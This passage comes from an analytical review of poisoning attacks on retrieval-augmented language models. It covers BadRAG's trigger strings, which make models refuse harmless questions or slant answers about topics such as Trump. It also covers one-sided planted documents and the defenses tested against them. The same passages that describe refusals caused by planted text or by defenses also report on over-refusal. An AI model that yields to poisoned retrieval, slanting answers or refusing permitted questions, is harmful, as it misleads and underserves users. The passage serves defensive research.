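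Answers about "Chinese" were the hardest to turn negative. Xue and colleagues attribute this to training data, since race is a long-debated subject and TikTok a recent one. If so, GPT-4 should resist steering on the subject in either direction, yet its positive answers rose by 44 points, compared with 29 for each of the other two subjects. A reluctance to disparage an ethnic group would explain both results better. Claude 3 had the smallest share of negative answers after the attack on all three subjects, and it also refused most often in the other test.

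### How much does the trigger add?

A refusal passage depends on its tuned string to be retrieved, because a claim about privacy is unrelated to a question about Trump or a film theme. But an article criticizing Trump is already about the subject of the question, so an ordinary retriever might well return it without any tuning. The trigger might then have little to do with the slant in the answer.

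The BadRAG paper has no control for this, such as planting the same articles in the same corpus without the strings and counting the negative answers again. The comparison with specially written hostile passages doesn't help, because it changes the articles and not the retrieval. The researchers also don't say how many of the ten retrieved passages were typically planted, so the 72% could reflect one hostile article among nine neutral passages or ten hostile articles.

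Two later papers show that one-sided documents can slant answers without a trigger. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) started with a corpus of 51,898 documents and 210 questions on 42 controversial topics. For each topic, they planted two to seven documents that all argued the same side. Language models had written these documents from real sources. Two human annotators reviewed 252 of the 588 documents and judged all 252 verifiable and clearly one-sided. The retriever used cosine similarity, the measure under which BadRAG had performed poorly in the independent rerun.

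A separate model labelled each answer as for (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), and the researchers averaged the labels. The average was +0.04 without planted documents. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the generator, the average changed as follows.

| Planted share of the documents on a topic | Documents in favor planted | Documents against planted |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
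| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The percentages are averages across topics and count only documents about each topic. At the highest level, the 294 planted documents were about 0.6% of the whole corpus. On average, fewer than two of the five documents the generator received were planted.

Yang and colleagues repeated the 18.9% test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-31B, Kimi-K2.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. All four shifted in the attacker's direction, and by similar amounts except for Gemma. When the planted documents argued against, Gemma reached only −0.095, with a confidence interval that extended to zero. The prompt's instruction to answer using only the retrieved documents may have made all the models easier to sway.

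Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, reached a similar result with an attacker who has no access to the retriever or the existing corpus. For each of 452 controversial questions, they planted one, five or ten model-written passages in a corpus of 4,662 Wikipedia pages. An automated fact-checker supported 73% to 79% of the checkable sentences in the planted passages, compared with 63% in the genuine ones, so a filter for false statements would have flagged less of the planted text.

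BadRAG measured slant by computing vectors for passages with varied opinions on a question and finding the direction in which those vectors differed most. A text's score is its position along that direction. The scores agreed closely with GPT-5.2's ratings of how strongly 350 passages supported or opposed a position (a rank correlation of 0.91). Answers from Llama-3-8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1 all moved toward the planted side by comparable amounts, even though the prompt asked the models to think critically. The shift grew with the number of passages. It was weaker on datasets with narrower questions, where it is harder to write a passage that is both accurate and one-sided.

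An attacker can therefore slant answers without a trigger, but BadRAG's effect looks larger. On Yang and colleagues' scale, GPT-4's answers about Trump would have averaged about +0.65 before the attack and no higher than −0.44 after it. This shift of at least 1.09 is about three times the one in their test, from +0.04 to −0.325. Tuned strings might explain some of the difference by getting more planted articles into the context. The older model or the choice of subject might also contribute, as might the different measures, since one team measured sentiment toward a person and the other measured positions on an issue.

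The trigger could also let an attacker cover more questions with fewer passages. BadRAG used ten passages for 300 questions about Trump. Wu and Saxena planted up to ten for every question, and Yang and colleagues planted up to seven for every five questions. But ten well-chosen articles about Trump might be retrieved for many of those 300 questions without any tuning, and we can't tell how many without the missing control.

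## Which defenses stop the attack, and what they cost

A defender can act when passages enter the corpus, when the retriever ranks them, or when the generator reads them. Zhang and colleagues tested seven defenses in RSB, and the table gives their results on Natural Questions. BadRAG was weak in this test, which used cosine similarity, so the table also includes AgentPoison, whose planted texts took all five places in the top-k. Its results are the best available guide to how these defenses would handle a full-strength trigger attack. The last column comes from the runs against Phantom. Even without a defense, the retriever never returned Phantom's texts, so these figures show roughly how much each defense reduces performance when no attack gets through.

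| Defense | BadRAG's success rate | AgentPoison's success rate | Accuracy when no attack gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 99% | 99% |
| Vector-length filter | 36% | 100% | 96% |
| Fluency filter | 35% | 100% | 96% |
| Paraphrasing | 34% | 48% | 69% |
| RobustRAG | 30% | 49% | 84% |
| InstructRAG | 15% | 4% | 98% |
| AstuteRAG | 1% | 8% | 95% |
| TrustRAG | 1% | 2% | 82% |

### Filters on the corpus

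The vector-length and fluency filters examine passages before anyone asks a question, so they don't slow down the answers. But they caught no poisoned passages on Natural Questions. Each filter classified 63% of the retrieved texts correctly during the BadRAG attack, which is the share of those texts that were genuine.

The vector-length filter, often called a norm filter, removes passages whose vectors are unusually long. Xue and colleagues expected it to fail because, by their account, BadRAG doesn't rely on long vectors. The RSB result doesn't settle whether they were right, since Zhang and colleagues did not report how the filter performed under the dot product, where long vectors probably helped BadRAG. If they used the same planted texts in both tests, the filter's failure still suggests that it would fail under the dot product too, because a text's vector has the same length under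 either measure. An operator could instead switch to cosine similarity, but a retriever trained for the dot product may then rank genuine passages less well, and an attacker can tune the planted texts for the new measure.

Fluency filters use perplexity to look for the meaningless string that COP produces. A language model estimates the probability of each token in the passage given the ones before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability, and it is high for gibberish.

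Xue and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, an early language model, and found it hard to tell planted passages from genuine ones. They explain that the string is much shorter than the fluent text after it, which dilutes its effect on the average. Suppose a string of 20 tokens with an average surprise of 8 comes before 180 tokens of ordinary prose with an average of 3. The whole passage then averages 3.5, which gives a perplexity of about 33, compared with 20 for the prose alone and nearly 3,000 for the string alone.

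That explanation fits the slanting attack, which uses whole news articles, but not the refusal attack, where the readable part is only a short claim and the string may well be longer. An operator can also undo the dilution by scoring a passage in short segments, so that the string gets its own score.

Other tests suggest that fluency filters can work, though not reliably. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) measured a perplexity of 143 for untouched Natural Questions documents and 989 for documents with strings tuned against Contriever. Documents from two attacks that use only readable text had perplexities of 119 and 74, so a filter would have passed them. In RSB, the fluency filter caught every retrieved BadRAG text on HotpotQA, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 1%, although the same filter had caught nothing on Natural Questions.

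Zhang and colleagues say both filters are generally weak because the texts in a large corpus vary so much that it is hard to choose a threshold. Their thresholds flagged no genuine texts in the BadRAG tests on these two datasets. Stricter thresholds might have caught more planted texts but also deleted some genuine ones. Some of the fluency results are also hard to explain. On the enlarged Natural Questions corpus, BadRAG succeeded 1% of the time without a defense and 30% with the fluency filter, even though the filter flagged no genuine texts there either.

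### Checks during retrieval

Xue and colleagues propose a defense that looks for the trigger in the question. The system masks one token at a time and recalculates the similarity score. If a poisoned passage ranks high only because of the trigger, its score drops sharply when the trigger is masked. An ordinary match depends on the whole question, so masking any one word should make less difference.

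Hiding one token at a time separated triggered questions from clean ones when the trigger was a single token. When the trigger was two tokens long, hiding one of them often left the score high, and the researchers had to hide two at once. A defender doesn't know how long the trigger is, and hiding more tokens to be safe also removes much of the meaning from clean questions, so their scores fall too and the two groups overlap. The number of combinations also grows quickly. A 12-token question has 66 pairs and 220 groups of three.

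Legitimate questions about a named person could also cause false alarms. If the system hides the name in a question about Trump's immigration policy, genuine passages about Trump will probably lose much of their similarity score too. Xue and colleagues plot the similarity scores but don't report a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

RAGMask, one of two defenses from Pathmanathan and colleagues, masks parts of the documents instead, so the defender doesn't have to guess the trigger. The retriever first fetches more documents than it needs. The system then masks each document a few tokens at a time, measuring its similarity to the question again each time. If masking a stretch lowers the similarity by more than a set amount, the system removes that stretch before ranking the documents again. With 20 documents and 40 stretches in each, this would take 800 extra runs of the retriever per question.

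RAGPart, their other defense, does most of its computation before a query arrives. It splits every document into N fragments, computes a vector for each, and averages the vectors of every possible group of k fragments. With five fragments in groups of three, each document gets ten averaged vectors. For each query, the system runs ten searches, each using a different one of these vectors per document, and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. A tuned string in one fragment has less influence because the system averages that fragment's vector with those of two clean fragments.

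Pathmanathan and colleagues derive a condition under which a single poisoned document loses the vote. They assume that a group is harmful only if at least two of its fragments are poisoned. If n fragments of the document are poisoned, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, the condition is:

C(N, k) − C(N − n, k) − n · C(N − n, k − 1) < ½ · C(N, k)

The left side starts with all the groups, then subtracts those with no poisoned fragment and those with exactly one. For five fragments in groups of three, two poisoned fragments give 10 − 1 − 6 = 3 harmful groups, which is below the limit of 5. Three poisoned fragments give 7, which is over the limit.

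The limit is stricter when several documents are planted for the same question. With ten of them, as in BadRAG, harmful groups must make up less than one eleventh of each document's groups. At these settings, that holds only if the string stays within one fragment. The string might fit in one fragment at the start of a long news article, but it would probably fill several in a refusal passage, which has little other text.

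The researchers tested RAGPart and RAGMask on Natural Questions and a financial dataset, using four retrievers and four attacks. Both defenses reduced the attacks' success. RAGPart reduced it slightly more, but RAGMask was better at keeping relevant documents in the results. BadRAG was not among the attacks. The most similar attack swapped tokens, and it rarely succeeded even without a defense. To save computing time, the researchers limited it to 30 rounds, whereas Zhong and colleagues had used 5,000 steps for their passages.

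RAGPart must also store ten times as many vectors at the settings above, or about 27 million for Natural Questions. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither defense can stop a planted document that is naturally similar to the question. A one-sided article about Trump, for example, is naturally similar to a question about him.

In RSB, adding five correct texts per question to the corpus cut BadRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 35% to 1%, a larger reduction than any filter achieved. For most questions, the retriever had returned only one text from the original corpus that supported the correct answer, which left room in the results for planted ones. But Zhang and colleagues knew the 100 target questions in advance and had GPT-4o-mini write texts supporting the known answers, while an operator would have to guess what users will ask. This seems most practical for a small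 set of predictable questions, such as those about a company's own products.

### Defenses in the generator

One defense is to have a language model paraphrase the question before retrieval. This barely affected BadRAG, probably because a good paraphrase of a question about Trump still mentions Trump. It worked better against AgentPoison, whose trigger is an unnatural string that a paraphrase may change or drop.

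RobustRAG has the generator answer from each retrieved passage separately, then builds a final answer from the keywords that recur across those answers. With five passages, this takes at least five calls to the model instead of one.

Paraphrasing and RobustRAG both seem to cause refusals themselves. When Phantom's texts were never retrieved, the system answered "I don't know" 30% of the time with paraphrasing, 14% with RobustRAG, and never without a defense. RSB counts "I don't know" as a success for the attacker, so BadRAG's success rates of 34% and 30% against these defenses probably include some refusals that the defenses caused.

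The three most effective defenses all let the model use what it already knows:

- InstructRAG asks the generator to explain how its answer follows from the passages, and to answer from its own knowledge if they are useless or harmful.
- AstuteRAG has the model write down what it knows about the question, merge this with the retrieved passages, and answer from the result.
- TrustRAG groups the retrieved texts by similarity and removes suspicious ones, then asks the model to answer from the remaining texts and its own knowledge.

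AstuteRAG has the best balance in the table, but it needs three model calls per question. With BadRAG's passages in the corpus, it answered 90% of the questions correctly, compared with 80% for TrustRAG and 65% without a defense. It was much less useful against false answers, reducing black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate only from 62% to 58%. Unlike a planted false answer, a refusal contains no alternative to what the model remembers, so any remembered answer can replace it.

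TrustRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate to 5%, but it often discarded every retrieved text, including harmless ones. Without an attack or a defense, the system's accuracy was 97% on Natural Questions and 98% on HotpotQA. With TrustRAG during the BadRAG attack, it was 80% and 54%. On the enlarged Natural Questions corpus, TrustRAG flagged every harmless text, and accuracy was 75%, compared with 99% for the undefended system under the same attack. The added texts all began with the same question, which may have made them look like a planted batch.

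Because every document was gone, that 75% is the share of questions GPT-4o-mini could answer from memory. Natural Questions covers facts in Wikipedia, which language models can often supply without retrieval. They can supply far less about a company's internal documents or last week's news, so the same fallback would produce guesses or the refusals that the attacker wanted. The figures for all three defenses are therefore likely too optimistic for the systems that need retrieval most.

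Another approach is to make the model less prone to needless refusals. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) gave models harmless questions with retrieved texts, some of which were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of these questions. They then averaged the model's internal activity at one layer over harmless questions it had answered, and subtracted the average over those it had refused. Adding a multiple of this difference while the model wrote its answers cut refusals to 4.3%, without retraining.

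This method requires access to the model's internals, so customers who use a model only through a company's interface can't apply it. The test also used retrieved texts that were actually harmful, whereas BadRAG makes harmless material look forbidden. The researchers chose their settings to maximize direct answers. They say the model still refuses requests it should refuse, but their results table covers only harmless questions, so the model may simply have become more willing to answer anything.

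### Balancing one-sided articles

RSB tested only BadRAG's refusal attack, and most of the defenses above offer little protection against slanted answers. Checking facts doesn't help because every statement in the planted articles can be true. The slant comes from the selection of articles the generator receives, so examining each article separately won't reveal it. Filters that look for unusual content can also miss the planted articles, since a critical article about Trump covers the same subject as a neutral one. Telling the model to be fair is easy, but as Yang and colleagues point out, a prompt can't supply the arguments missing from the context.

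One proposed defense controls the mix of retrieved documents. A small classifier labels each candidate document as supporting, opposing or neutral on the issue. The system then gives the language model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, along with an instruction to avoid bias.

Without this defense, the planted documents moved the average answer 0.115 to 0.373 away from neutral on a scale from −1 to +1. The defense moved it back by 0.106 to 0.350, removing most of the slant. The improvement was statistically clear except at the lowest level of poisoning, where there was little slant to remove. The average moved toward neutral for all four models tested from different vendors, but a slant of 0.045 to 0.063 remained when the planted documents argued in favor. For 20 candidates, the classifier added about 1.5% to the time needed to generate an answer on a GPU and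 16% on a CPU.

In principle, the same quota would limit BadRAG's hostile articles to two of the five passages, however well their strings were tuned. This would work only if the classifier labelled the articles correctly and the candidates included enough other material to fill the remaining places, which they wouldn't if ten planted articles filled all the candidate places. A fixed quota would also misrepresent the research when the evidence is lopsided, for example by returning two documents on each side of whether vaccines cause autism.

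### Attackers who know the defense

RSB's results are for the attacks as published, and an attacker who knows which defense a system uses can change the attack to evade it. TriShieldRAG, a defense from July 2026, cut the success rate of a PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1% but failed against an attacker who adapted to it. AstuteRAG and TrustRAG, which held BadRAG's success rate to 1%, could fail in the same way.

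Certified defenses such as RobustRAG and PRA-RAG come with a proof that the damage stays within a limit whatever the attacker writes, as long as no more than a stated number of the retrieved passages are poisoned. RobustRAG's proof is possible because the generator reads each passage separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. Suppose the system retrieves five passages for the question about the Mission: Impossible theme, and one is planted. If the other four all name the composer, four of the five answers will name him and at most one will give the attacker's answer.

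The proof also depends on how many genuine passages contain the answer. If only one of those four names the composer, the count is one against one, and the proof no longer guarantees the right answer. Pathmanathan and colleagues object that such defenses need several retrieved documents that each contain the full answer, and that real systems often lack them. The Natural Questions corpus usually supplied only one such document per question.

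BadRAG can also get more poisoned passages retrieved than the defense allows for. In RSB, its retrieval score of 0.72 under the dot product means that, on average, about 3.6 of the five retrieved passages were planted. When most passages are poisoned, a vote among them favors the attacker.
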